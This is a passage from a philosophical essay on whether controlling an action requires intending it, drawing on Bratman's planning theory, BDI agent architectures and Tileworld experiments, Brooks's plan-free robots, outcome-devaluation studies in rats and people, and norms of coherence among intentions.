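None of these examples counts against the third reading, since video-game players, bombers and basketball players can all make plans. In *Valuing and the Will* (2000), Bratman asked what one would have to add to a simpler agent to get a planning agent. He used a method called creature construction, which he traces to Grice in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). It involves designing a series of imaginary creatures, each with an ability the previous one lacked, and asking what the new ability is good for.

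Bratman's series starts with a creature that has beliefs and desires and does whatever it most wants to do at the time. Later creatures can reflect on their desires in light of what they know and deliberate about what to do, but they still have to work everything out when the time comes to act. This is a handicap for a creature with limited time to think, projects that take weeks, and neighbours who need to know what it will do. So Bratman gives the next creature plans. The creatures after that can cope with temptation, and the last ones have policies about how much weight to give their own desires when they deliberate. Bratman uses these policies to explain what it is to value something.

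When the first creature stalks a bird, it creeps forward when the bird looks away, changes direction when the bird hops to another branch, and gives up when a dog appears. It has a goal and corrects its course because of what it wants and perceives. If this is control, then a creature can have control without being able to form plans, and the third reading is false on Bratman's account of intention. Bratman doesn't put it in those terms, but he says in the 2022 lecture that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly lists the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider as a different level of action from intentional action.

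In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow reports that Bratman has given squirrels, dogs and cats as examples of agents that don't plan. Asarnow uses creature construction to find out how much such agents could do together. He builds a series of agents with beliefs, desires and some grasp of each other's minds, but no intentions, and argues that they could still act together much as planners do. However, they couldn't extend a shared activity over a long time. Two of them could go for a walk, each watching the other and adjusting its pace, but they couldn't arrange to go next Tuesday. If Asarnow is right, even quite delicate control, in which each agent's adjustments depend on the other's, doesn't require plans.

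An imaginary series of creatures can't show where real animals belong in it. A squirrel burying nuts in October may or may not be planning for January, and only experiments could help to decide. The first creature in the series already has beliefs and desires, so the series also can't settle whether anything simpler, such as a thermostat or perhaps a spider, has control.

A defender of the third reading might also say that the stalking creature is settled on catching the bird, if only for half a minute, and that this is enough for intention. A cat stalking one bird does tend to ignore the others, which gives this reply some support. But being settled in this way is much less than having a plan, so the reply saves the third reading by weakening what intention requires. If intention does require a plan, the third reading implies that agents that can't plan don't control what they do. Asarnow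 counts some small children among these agents, and it is hard to believe that such a child doesn't control the spoon she is steering towards her mouth.

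## 1988–1995: Software with intentions

Twelve years before he described his series of imaginary creatures, Bratman helped design a planning agent that programmers could build. He worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack, AI researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed an architecture for the agent, meaning a design for the program's main parts and how they work together.

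Planning programs of the time usually worked out a whole sequence of actions before starting any of them, as if the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theorists described agents that choose the best available option. But a real agent that tried to do this at every moment would fall behind, because the calculation takes time and the options change while it runs. Bratman and colleagues proposed that an agent's existing plans should reduce how much it has to think, as they do for the Friday traveller.

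### A planner on paper

The program has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would achieve which results, and a separate store of plans that it has adopted. Only the adopted plans consist of intentions.

Suppose the program has adopted a plan to read a certain book today. The plan doesn't say how to get the book, so a component called the means-end reasoner proposes options, such as going to the library or to a bookshop. Another component, the opportunity analyser, responds to changes in the surroundings by proposing options that need not serve any existing plan. A filter then discards any options, from either component, that are incompatible with the adopted plans. If the program plans to spend all its cash on lunch, the filter discards the option of buying the book with cash but keeps that of paying by card. The program then weighs the remaining options, and whatever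 it chooses becomes a new intention.

The filter has to be quick, or it would use up the time it is supposed to save. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, even though this would let through some conflicting options and block some compatible ones.

An agent that ignored every incompatible option would also ignore emergencies. The filter therefore has an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option despite the clash. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a clashing option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast down, it does better to be cautious and drop the plan to replace the tube. If the old tube is repairable, Rosie may deliberate for a long time and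 find that repair is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the delay. If a different spare tube is lying nearby, it is usually sensible to be bold and ignore it, unless the spare is better and comparing the two would have been quick.

No design can ensure that an agent reopens its plans only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change. The agent would have to know in advance how its deliberation would turn out, in which case it could switch plans without deliberating.

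### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to define intention exactly, in a logic of belief, choice and time. Their central idea is a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write more or less like this:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, ALWAYS ¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p))

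In words, an agent x has a persistent goal that p if x has chosen a future in which p comes true later, believes that p isn't true yet, and won't drop this choice before believing either that p is true or that it never will be. An intention to do an action a is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(x, a) ≡ P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark stands for a test of whether the belief is present, and the semicolon means "followed by". So the agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. Requiring this belief excludes cases in which the agent does *a* without realising it.

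This definition includes commitment, but it builds intentions out of beliefs and choices, which is the kind of reduction Bratman had argued against. It takes belief and choice as given, so what counts as an intention depends on what counts as a belief or a choice. If a thermostat's reading counted as a belief and its setting as a choice, the thermostat would come close to having a persistent goal whenever the room cooled, because it keeps heating until the reading reaches 20.

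The computer scientist Munindar Singh noticed in 1992 that, on this definition, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Someone who has just rung a bell believes they have just rung it, so they can't have a persistent goal of having just rung it. Creel and colleagues solve this by requiring every intended action to have an intended outcome. A lumberjack's second chop is meant to make a deeper cut than the first, and a second ring of an alarm is meant to warn whoever is within earshot by then. They conclude that nobody should intend an action for its own sake. That is hard to accept if Hursthouse is right about people who jump for joy, because they may well repeat the jump without intending a further outcome.

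### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) instead treated belief, desire and intention (BDI) as three separate states. In their logic, an agent's beliefs are a set of possible worlds, each branching into the futures still open to the agent. Goals are mutually consistent desires that the agent believes it can achieve. Intentions pick out the futures the agent has committed to trying to bring about.

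Their logic allows someone to intend to have a tooth filled, believe that this always hurts, and not intend the pain. This is possible because the worlds that represent her goals can include one with a painless filling, even though she believes no filling is painless. This agrees with Bratman's view of the Strategic Bomber, though he based his view on what people try to find ways to do.

Keeping intention separate let Rao and Georgeff describe agents that differ only in when they give up an intention.

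| Agent | Keeps an intention to bring about p until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that p is true |
| Single-minded | it believes that p is true, or no longer believes that p is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes that p is true, or no longer has p as a goal |

Suppose each of the three robots intends to fetch a book from a library, and the library burns down. The blind robot still intends to fetch the book, while the other two give up when they learn of the fire. If the library is fine but the robots no longer have any use for the book, only the open-minded one gives up.

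Rao and Georgeff proved that a blind agent, which drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, will eventually believe it has succeeded. This follows from their assumption that no intention lasts forever. If the agent's beliefs are true, it will succeed. But as Rao and Georgeff point out, the proof never uses their axiom that agents act on their intentions, so it would hold even if the agent did nothing and the result came about by luck. Singh had a similar complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theory. Rao and Georgeff went on to prove a better theorem about single-minded agents that do only what they intend and don't forget what their actions are supposed to achieve. Even so, the logic describes intentions that come true and explains little about how an agent keeps a movement on course while making it.

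Engineers also built systems of this kind. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) had already described a mobile robot "endowed with the psychological attitudes of belief, desire, and intention". By 1995, when Rao and Georgeff published a simpler, practical version of their model, an air-traffic management system based on it was being tested at Sydney airport.

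### Testing commitment in Tileworld

None of this work showed that commitment helps an agent. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Holes and tiles appear and disappear as the agent works. It is deliberately artificial so that experimenters can change one feature at a time.

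In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation. They varied how fast the world changed compared with the agent, how long planning took, and how often the agent reconsidered its plan. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the points it could have scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly enough for their plans to stay useful. When it changed fast, cautious agents could do better, especially if planning took little time.

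Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and each step or reconsideration takes one unit of time. The bold agent arrives after 10 units and the cautious agent after 20. If the hole lasts for 15 units, only the bold agent fills it. But if the hole disappears after 4, the bold agent walks another six steps for nothing, while the cautious agent notices within a step and can try another hole.

*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a later, larger experiment by Pollack in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack ran each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it perceived.

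The most committed agent did better on average at every rate of change, but the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest world or the fastest. In the slowest there was usually enough time to think anyway, and in the fastest both agents failed at nearly everything. The advantage was greatest in between, reaching roughly 0.1 on a normalised scale of effectiveness. Pollack's explanation is that in a faster world an agent loses more by taking time to think, but a committed agent also loses more with each opportunity it passes up.

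Cautious agents never overtook bold ones in Pollack's results, though they could in Kinny and Georgeff's. This may be because Pollack used the filter from the 1988 design, which blocks only options that conflict with current plans. Either way, commitment is useful when thinking is slow and plans don't go out of date too quickly. These are the conditions in which Bratman had said people need plans.

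But the experiments don't show that control requires commitment. The least committed agent also got tiles into holes and changed course when a hole vanished. It made plans, but it reconsidered them whenever it perceived a change, so it was not a planning agent in Bratman's sense. Although it was less effective than the other agents in most worlds, it still seems to have controlled where the tiles went.

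### Robots without plans

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rodney Brooks was building robots that acted without plans. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots made of many simple units that run in parallel. Each unit connects sensing directly to movement and communicates very little with the others. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

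Herbert, a robot from Brooks's lab, collected empty drink cans. The part that found cans drove the robot until its arm was in front of one, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller started the reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped. No part of the robot contained an instruction to collect cans. In a later remark quoted by Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks allowed partial models of the world but rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine".

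Herbert nevertheless had a goal, at least by Wright's test, since its builders put those units together because they would tend to get cans. It also adjusted to obstacles and moving people. If that is control, Herbert controlled its movements without intending anything, or even having an aim. Its builders did not steer it around the chairs, though they did have intentions, as the householder did in the thermostat case.

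A defender of the third reading could draw a different objection from Brooks's own words, that Herbert's parts, rather than Herbert, were controlling things. Brooks wrote that such a robot has "no central purposeful locus of control", in a passage that *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) compares with Dennett's theory of consciousness. He described the robot as a collection of competing behaviours and said that central control exists only in the eye of the observer. But control that isn't central can still belong to the robot as a whole. A spider's legs may be organised in much the same way, and the spider still seems to be walking.

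Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that creatures can control a startling amount of intelligent activity without reasoning or thought, but argued that they can go only so far without concepts. Herbert could not have taken a meeting into account and put off collecting cans until Friday. That is a good reason to give some robots plans, but it doesn't show that Herbert lacked control over its arm.

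### Is playing the role enough?

It is unclear whether the planning programs had intentions or only data structures with that name. Functionalists hold that a state counts as an intention if it has the right role, meaning the right causes and effects. Bratman explained intentions largely by their roles, and the 1988 design reproduces several of those roles. An electronic calendar that rejects clashing appointments doesn't intend to go to any meetings, but it reproduces only one of them.

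John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to have a mind, because a program manipulates symbols by their shape and nothing in it gives them meaning. On his view, the symbol for a picture tube in Rosie's plans is about picture tubes only because the programmers use it that way. One could reply that a camera and an arm connect Rosie's symbol to real tubes, but Searle answered such replies by arguing that sensors merely supply the program with more symbols.

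Another objection is that the programs perform the roles too thinly. An experimenter chose how committed each Tileworld agent would be, and the agent could not ask whether a plan was still worth keeping for any reason its designers had not provided for. Bratman himself distinguished a theory of rationality for reflective planners like us from the AI project of designing a planner with limited resources, and suggested that different standards might suit them. More recently, Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that a system can have goals, memory and planning and still fail to be an agent, because agency depends on how such parts are organised over time. This seems right, but it is less of a problem for the 1988 design than for a mere list of components, since the design is mostly about how the parts work together. As for the lack of reflection, people don't choose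 most of their habits of reconsideration either. The programs' intentions may be narrow and simple ones, much as a chess program's knowledge of chess is narrow. (The question comes up again with language-model agents that keep written plans.)

The third reading has a problem on either view. If playing the role is enough, the planning programs could intend things but Herbert could not, and Herbert still seems to have controlled its arm. If playing the role is not enough, the planning programs are more examples of control by something that can't intend. Defenders of the third reading could deny that any of these machines controlled anything, but they would need a reason other than the machines' lack of intentions, since whether control requires intention is the point in dispute.

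## 1990–2017: Experiments on control and intention

A programmer can look up which plans a planning program has adopted, but psychologists have to infer from a rat's behaviour whether it presses a lever to get food or only out of habit. They use a test called outcome devaluation, which researchers have since tried on AI systems too.

### Putting a rat off its food

A hungry rat first learns that pressing a lever produces food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the rat averse to the pellets, for instance by letting it eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. They then return it to the lever and count how often it presses while no food arrives. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should now press less, while one whose pressing is just a response to its surroundings should continue as before. If pellets still arrived during the test,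 either kind of rat could learn from them to stop pressing, and the experimenters couldn't tell the two apart.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats two kinds of food, one that they earned by pressing and one that they got whatever they did. The experimenters then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

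Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it passes this test and a habit if it fails. This is a narrow sense of "goal". On Wright's account even a habit has a goal, since the rat presses because pressing has tended to bring food.

### Does practice make habits?

In later experiments by Dickinson's group, rats with a lot of training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. This suggested that practice turns goal-directed action into habit, but the effect has been inconsistent. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only while a tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less once they no longer wanted the pellets, although other methods produce habits after about 360 rewarded presses. The difference depended on how predictable the food was.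 Rats formed a habit if they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not if they could earn one during only half of the tones. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to their actions when they can predict the results.

Other results don't fit a steady shift from goal-directed action to habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats failed the test after 2 or 8 sessions, passed after 16, and failed again after 31. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less when they had just had some, even after at least 100 training sessions.

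The evidence for people is weaker. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to find such an effect, two of them in attempts to repeat Tricomi's study. In another of the five, 74 students pressed pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Students who had practised each response 33 times were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than students who had practised it twice.

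Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of the people who kept pressing for an unwanted snack still wanted it, perhaps to eat later. They used money instead, and a response that had earned money now lost it. Among 107 people, the amount of training again made no difference, and few kept pressing. Those who did tended to be people for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three further experiments, in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely instead of more. People with three days of training cut back on pressing as much as people with less training.

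A rat that presses a lever out of habit still controls its paw, and would presumably reach further if someone moved the lever back. It controls the movement in order to press the lever, but no longer in order to get something it wants.

### Beliefs and desires without plans

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on both. The belief is that the action brings about a certain outcome, and the desire is for that outcome. Experimenters test the role of the desire by devaluing the outcome, and the role of the belief by changing what the action brings about.

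Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the second test. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives the example of a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal means food, and pecks at the signal. The experimenters then withhold the food whenever it pecks, and the pigeon eventually stops. Food now follows the signal again, so the pigeon starts pecking again and loses the food. One bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments still succeed often enough to go on believing that their approach works. But the pigeon started pecking again because it got food when it had *not* pecked, which is no reason to believe that pecking produces food.

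Failing a test doesn't prove that an animal lacks the relevant belief or desire. If rats have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry, making them thirsty changes how much they work for it only if they have drunk it while thirsty before. As Heyes and Dickinson point out, an experimenter who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a belief and a desire.

Heyes and Dickinson call behaviour that meets their criteria "intentional", meaning that it depends on states which are *about* something, as beliefs and desires are. They don't mean that the animal has intentions in Bratman's sense, and the devaluation test gives no evidence that it does. A rat passes if it connects pressing with pellets and no longer wants pellets. It can pass without having settled on anything earlier, filled in the details of a plan, or turned down an attractive option because it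 clashed with one. The first creature in Bratman's series, which does what it most wants at the time, would pass too. Evidence of a plan would have to come from something else, such as preparations for a need that the animal doesn't have yet.

Even "belief" may be too strong a word for what the rat has. *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) argues that learned associations between responses and outcomes can capture the psychology of belief and desire. It is safer to say only that the rat has a belief-like state and a desire-like state. On Davidson's 1963 account, those states may be enough for the rat to press with the intention of getting food. If so, the rat is not a counterexample to the third reading, on which only creatures that can intend have control. On Bratman's account it is a likely counterexample, though passing the test doesn't show whether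 rats can plan.

### When the target jumps

Experimenters can tell people what to do and ask them what they noticed. In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (1991), Castiello and two colleagues asked people to reach for and grasp an object that sometimes moved just as their hand started moving. They asked them to correct the reach, and to shout "Tah!" as soon as they became aware that the object had moved.

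When the object moved, the hand reached its peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds, compared with 120 when the object stayed still. The researchers took this earlier peak as the start of the correction. The shout came 420 milliseconds after the object moved, more than 300 milliseconds after the correction began. Neither task slowed the other, because the corrections were just as fast without the shout, and the shout was just as slow when people didn't reach.

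A shout takes time to produce, so people probably noticed the jump somewhat before 420 milliseconds. In any case, the correction fit their intention to grasp the object wherever it was, and they had agreed to correct their reach if it moved. We learn more from the finding about awareness than about intention, and for the first reading it adds little to the case of the typist, who doesn't intend each keystroke as such.

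Pisella and seven colleagues (2000) tested whether people could control a fast hand movement as instructed when its target jumped. People sat at a touch screen and moved a fingertip quickly from a starting point to a green dot 22.5 centimetres above it. In 20% of trials, the dot jumped a little under two centimetres to one side as the finger left the screen. The researchers told six people to follow the dot if it jumped and another six to stop. Each group made 4,800 movements under various time limits.

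In the group that was supposed to stop, the finger still landed on the dot's new position in 9% of trials where the dot jumped, significantly more often than it landed on that position when the dot stayed still. Participants realised their mistake when they touched the dot, and were very frustrated.

The timing suggests that the forbidden corrections weren't careless mistakes, which should turn up in slow and fast movements alike. These corrections were confined to movements lasting between about 200 and 300 milliseconds. In both groups, corrections first appeared in movements of about 200 milliseconds, and the instruction began to make a difference only at 240. Between those durations, movements went to the new position just as often when people were trying to stop as when they were trying to follow the dot.

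Another two groups of six saw a green dot and a red dot, which sometimes swapped colours as the finger set off. The swap put the green dot in a new place, as in the first experiment, but people who had to stop made no significant number of forbidden corrections. People who had to follow the green dot could do so only by taking longer. Pisella and colleagues concluded that the hand has an "automatic pilot", which responds to a change of place but not of colour.

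They also tested a 29-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged both sides of the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. She made no forbidden corrections, while three healthy people made them in about 10% of jumps. She could stop as quickly as they could. She could also follow the dot when asked, but usually slowly. The healthy people said that redirecting the finger took less concentration than stopping it, but she found stopping easier because she could redirect her finger only after working out which way the dot had gone.

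### Three levels of intention

If people can intend a movement without being aware of it, perhaps the forbidden corrections were intended after all. Elisabeth Pacherie's 2008 model allows for something like this. It has three levels of intention, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, call distal, proximal and motor.

Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, applies the model to an opera singer who flies in for one performance of *Don Giovanni* in an unfamiliar production. The singer's distal intention, a plan to perform the part, guides weeks of preparation. On the night, a proximal intention fits the plan to the situation, so that the singer goes to this door now, perhaps suppressing a move learned in an earlier production. Motor intentions specify the movements and work too fast for deliberation. Proximal intentions have to be consistent with the singer's other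 intentions and beliefs, but motor intentions are insensitive to them.

On Pacherie's view, the lower levels correct small errors by themselves, and a higher level takes over when they can't. This fits the experiments with the dots. If the motor level registers places but not colours, it can correct for a jump, but the slower level above has to correct for a swap of colours.

The model suggests a defense of the first reading. A typist could have a motor intention to strike each key, and a person told to stop could have a motor intention to touch the dot while intending, at a higher level, not to touch it. This defense depends on whether motor intentions are really intentions.

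Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that the representations driving bodily movement are distinct from intentions. They accept that some of these motor representations represent outcomes and not just muscle contractions. Certain signs of motor activity in the brain stay the same whether someone grasps an object with ordinary pliers, which requires closing the hand, or with reverse pliers, which requires opening it. Both movements have the same outcome, grasping the object. Such a representation can therefore direct an action towards an outcome, as an intention does.

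An intention can be a premise or a conclusion in practical reasoning. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that a motor representation can't, because it has a different format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can describe the same route, but it is easier to count river crossings from the map. An intention has the format of a sentence, while motor representations have a format of their own, which people also use when they imagine moving. Imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it, and imagining grasping a cup takes more effort if the handle points the wrong way.

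The argument from format is indirect because it infers a representation's format from how long tasks take and how hard they are. The forbidden corrections are more direct evidence that motor representations are not intentions in Bratman's sense. People who notice that their intentions conflict usually drop one of them, but here the person could only watch, annoyed, as an aim they had not settled on drove their finger.

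In *Motor Intentions* (2017), Chiara Brozzo argues that some states that Pacherie counts as intentions break the rules that intentions should obey, but that others obey them and are as detailed as some motor representations. If she is right, the first reading can cover more of a skilled movement than its critics suppose, but her argument doesn't help it cover a movement the person was trying to prevent.

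### The interface problem

If intentions and motor representations are separate, it is puzzling that they work together so well. Someone who intends to empty a frying pan usually grips it in a way that suits emptying it rather than carrying it. The intention and the motor representation both specify outcomes, and these outcomes match, meaning that one would normally bring about or amount to the other. Butterfill's *Twin Interface Problems* defines matching more formally. The match is not accidental, yet no single process of reasoning contains both states. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this puzzle the interface problem.

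Their own answer is that an intention can get part of its content from a motor representation. The intention is, roughly, to do *that*, where "that" refers to whatever outcome the motor representation specifies. One difficulty is that the motor representation must already exist for the intention to refer to it, whereas we would expect the intention to come first and activate the motor representation.

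Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie answered in 2017 by appealing to what people have learned to do. Many people can recognise a pirouette, but only those who can also do one have what Mylopoulos and Pacherie call an executable concept of it. Practice has linked this concept to a motor schema, a stored outline of the movement that leaves details such as speed and direction open. An intention to pirouette contains the concept and so activates the right schema, and the present situation then supplies the details.

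This account gets the order right and explains why people have to practise. Critics object that it assumes what it should explain, which is how a concept becomes linked to the right movement. Defenders reply that ordinary associative learning can make the link, since a learner repeatedly thinks of the movement while attempting it. Critics also object that something still has to translate between the two formats. Some philosophers avoid this problem by giving executable concepts a motor format, and Joshua Shepherd avoids it by allowing intentions to have contents in both formats.

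A recent article, *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, connects this dispute to deviant causation. If a climber decides to let go but his hands go limp from horror before he can open them, the missing element may have been a motor representation of opening his hands. But that explains little unless we also know how an intention normally produces the right motor representation, so anyone who gives this answer needs a solution to the interface problem.

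The second reading also needs an interface, because the interface is how a grip or a keystroke comes to serve an intention rather than just occur while someone has one.

### Is fine adjustment a kind of control?

Philosophers of skill disagree about whether the motor system's adjustments count as control. Ellen Fridland argued in 2014 that a theory of skill has to explain the exact, subtle ways in which performers adjust what they are doing, and that Jason Stanley and Hubert Dreyfus had both failed to do so. Stanley holds that skilled action is guided by knowledge of facts, while Dreyfus holds that experts respond to a situation without thinking about it. In Fridland's view, both leave the fine adjustments to a passive, automatic mechanism. Fridland counts motor control as one of three kinds of control that make up a skill, along with strategy and a trained form of attention.

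The disagreement is partly about the word "automatic". Fridland accepts that a skilled action can be automatic in several ordinary senses and still have a goal. Denis Buehler agrees in *Skilled guidance* that parts of skilled action may be automatic in some sense, but denies that skilled action is reflex-like and entirely inflexible. Wayne Wu has since defined "automatic" and "controlled" so that one action can have features of both kinds.

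Pisella and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The fast corrections were automatic in that people couldn't prevent them in time, but they were also flexible, since the finger changed course towards a new location. Showing that a mechanism adjusts well isn't enough to show that the *person* does, however, because the mechanism that widens the pupils adjusts well too. Fridland's case is stronger for skills such as tennis than for pointing at dots, because a tennis player's small wrist movements, unlike pupil responses, have been shaped by years of practice to suit the shots the player wants to play.

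### Corrections against an instruction

A typist doesn't think about the individual keys, but a defender of the first reading could still argue that some vague or unnoticed intention covers them. This is much harder to argue when a person intends *not* to do something and their hand does it anyway. The forbidden corrections were goal-directed, because the finger changed course to reach the dot. If the people controlled those corrections, they controlled something without intending it, and the first reading is false.

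Its defenders will say that the hand's automatic pilot was in control and the person wasn't. The frustration supports them, because people don't usually feel that way about what they control. But the people who had to follow the dot made the same corrections, equally often and at the same speed, in movements lasting up to 240 milliseconds. It seems natural to say that *they* redirected their fingers. If so, their control over those corrections can't have come from intending to make them, since that intention had not yet affected their movements. Defenders could deny that these people were in control either, but they would then have to say that a person who steadies a slipping cup isn't in control of the first and most useful part of the movement. That is hard to accept, though not impossible, so the experiment weakens the first reading without quite refuting it.

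A defender of the second reading can answer more easily that the correction served the people's intention to touch the dot. They had also decided to stop if it jumped, but in the fastest movements this decision took effect too late. Similarly, if someone cancels a parcel order a minute after the van has left, a driver who goes round some roadworks is still carrying out the order. In the experiment with colours, the automatic pilot didn't follow the green dot when the colours swapped, so it serves the intention imperfectly, but it can still serve that intention without being suited to every circumstance.

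The answer stretches the word "serve", since these people had never wanted to touch a dot that had jumped. It is less convincing for another patient, with frontal lobe damage, whom Pisella and colleagues tested in a preliminary experiment. She corrected her movement every time the dot jumped, although she could repeat the instruction to stop throughout. It is hard to argue that her decision to stop merely came too late. Perhaps she understood the instruction but never formed the intention to follow it, in which case she still intended to touch the dot.

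## 2005–2026: Coherence and the pursuit of goals

The people who tried not to follow the jumping dot were at odds with themselves for a few hundredths of a second, but a person's intentions can conflict for weeks. Bratman held that a person's plans should be consistent, include the means necessary to carry them out and be fairly stable. Since about 2005, philosophers have argued over what, if anything, is wrong with someone whose plans don't meet these standards. The dispute bears on control because an agent that undoes its own work may never reach its goals, whether or not it has plans.

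### Four norms on intention

The norms forbid certain combinations of attitudes. The Friday traveller, who is going to see a sister by train, could break each of them.

| Norm | What it forbids | How the traveller breaks it | The cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with belief | Intending to do something while believing that one won't do it | Believes the line will be closed, but still intends to take the 9:40 | A morning on an empty platform |
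| Joint consistency | Having intentions that one believes can't all succeed | Has £100, but intends to spend £60 on the ticket, £30 on a present and £30 on dinner | No money left for dinner |
| Means-end coherence | Intending an end without intending a means that one believes is necessary and must intend now | Believes that ticket sales end on Thursday night, but doesn't intend to buy one that night | No seat on the train |
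| Stability | Giving up an intention without a special reason | Keeps switching between the 9:40 and the 10:10 | A fee for each exchange, and a sister who doesn't know when to expect anyone |

The norm on belief forbids believing that one will fail but allows being unsure of success, so Bratman's cyclist, who plans to stop at the bookshop but may forget, doesn't break it. The norm of joint consistency has to cover all of a person's intentions at once, since the traveller could afford any two of the three purchases but not all three. Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* quotes Bratman's wording of the norm on means, which applies only when it is time to intend them. The traveller could therefore sensibly leave the matter open on Monday if tickets were on sale all week.

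None of the norms prescribes how to resolve an incoherence. On Thursday night the traveller can become coherent by deciding to buy a ticket or by giving up the trip. Bratman also calls the forbidden combinations irrational only "pro tanto", which allows rare exceptions, such as cases that resemble the paradox of the preface.

Desires don't have to cohere in this way, as Bratman notes in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency* (2016), so something has to explain why intentions do.

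### What is wrong with incoherence?

The bad consequences in the table explain why coherence is a good habit. But suppose the traveller lets Thursday night go by without intending to buy a ticket, and then the sister gets flu and cancels. The incoherence has done no harm, yet the traveller still seems to have been irrational. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, compares this difficulty to an old problem for people who justify honesty by its generally good results. They have trouble explaining why someone shouldn't lie when a lie would clearly do more good. Similarly, if coherent plans matter only because they usually work out well, there seems to be nothing wrong with an incoherent plan that does no harm.

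Perhaps the fault lies in the traveller's beliefs. Gilbert Harman thought that people who intend to do something believe, at least roughly, that they will do it. If so, the traveller believes on Thursday night that the visit will happen, that it will happen only if they buy a ticket that night, and that they won't buy one. These beliefs can't all be true, and inconsistent beliefs are a fault even when they do no harm. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have also traced norms on intention to norms on belief. Velleman thinks that agents always want to know what they are doing, and incoherent plans presumably make this harder.

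Bratman replied that people can be wrong about what they intend. Suppose the traveller mistakenly believes that they intend to buy the ticket, and so expects to buy it. The traveller's beliefs fit together, but their intentions still don't, and they have no intention that would lead them to buy the ticket. The cyclist is also a problem for this approach, because he has an intention without the matching belief.

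In 2005 Niko Kolodny and Joseph Raz argued, more radically, that coherence as such gives nobody a reason to do anything. Kolodny doubted that a well-ordered mind belongs with friends, justice, art and science among the things people care about for their own sake. He also thought it didn't help to call coherence a virtue. As Brunero recounts, Kolodny pointed out that a gangster's crime may display courage, but that gives the gangster no reason to commit it. Kolodny thought the pressure people feel to be coherent comes from the reasons they believe they have. If the traveller thinks there is a compelling reason to buy a ticket, they will feel they ought to buy it, without any further demand for coherence.

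Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, likewise looked to what makes an end worth pursuing, arguing that the value of an action gives people reasons to do it. If the visit is worth making, that is also a reason to buy the ticket, because the ticket makes the visit possible. If the traveller planned to swindle the sister, the intention alone would not be a reason to buy the ticket.

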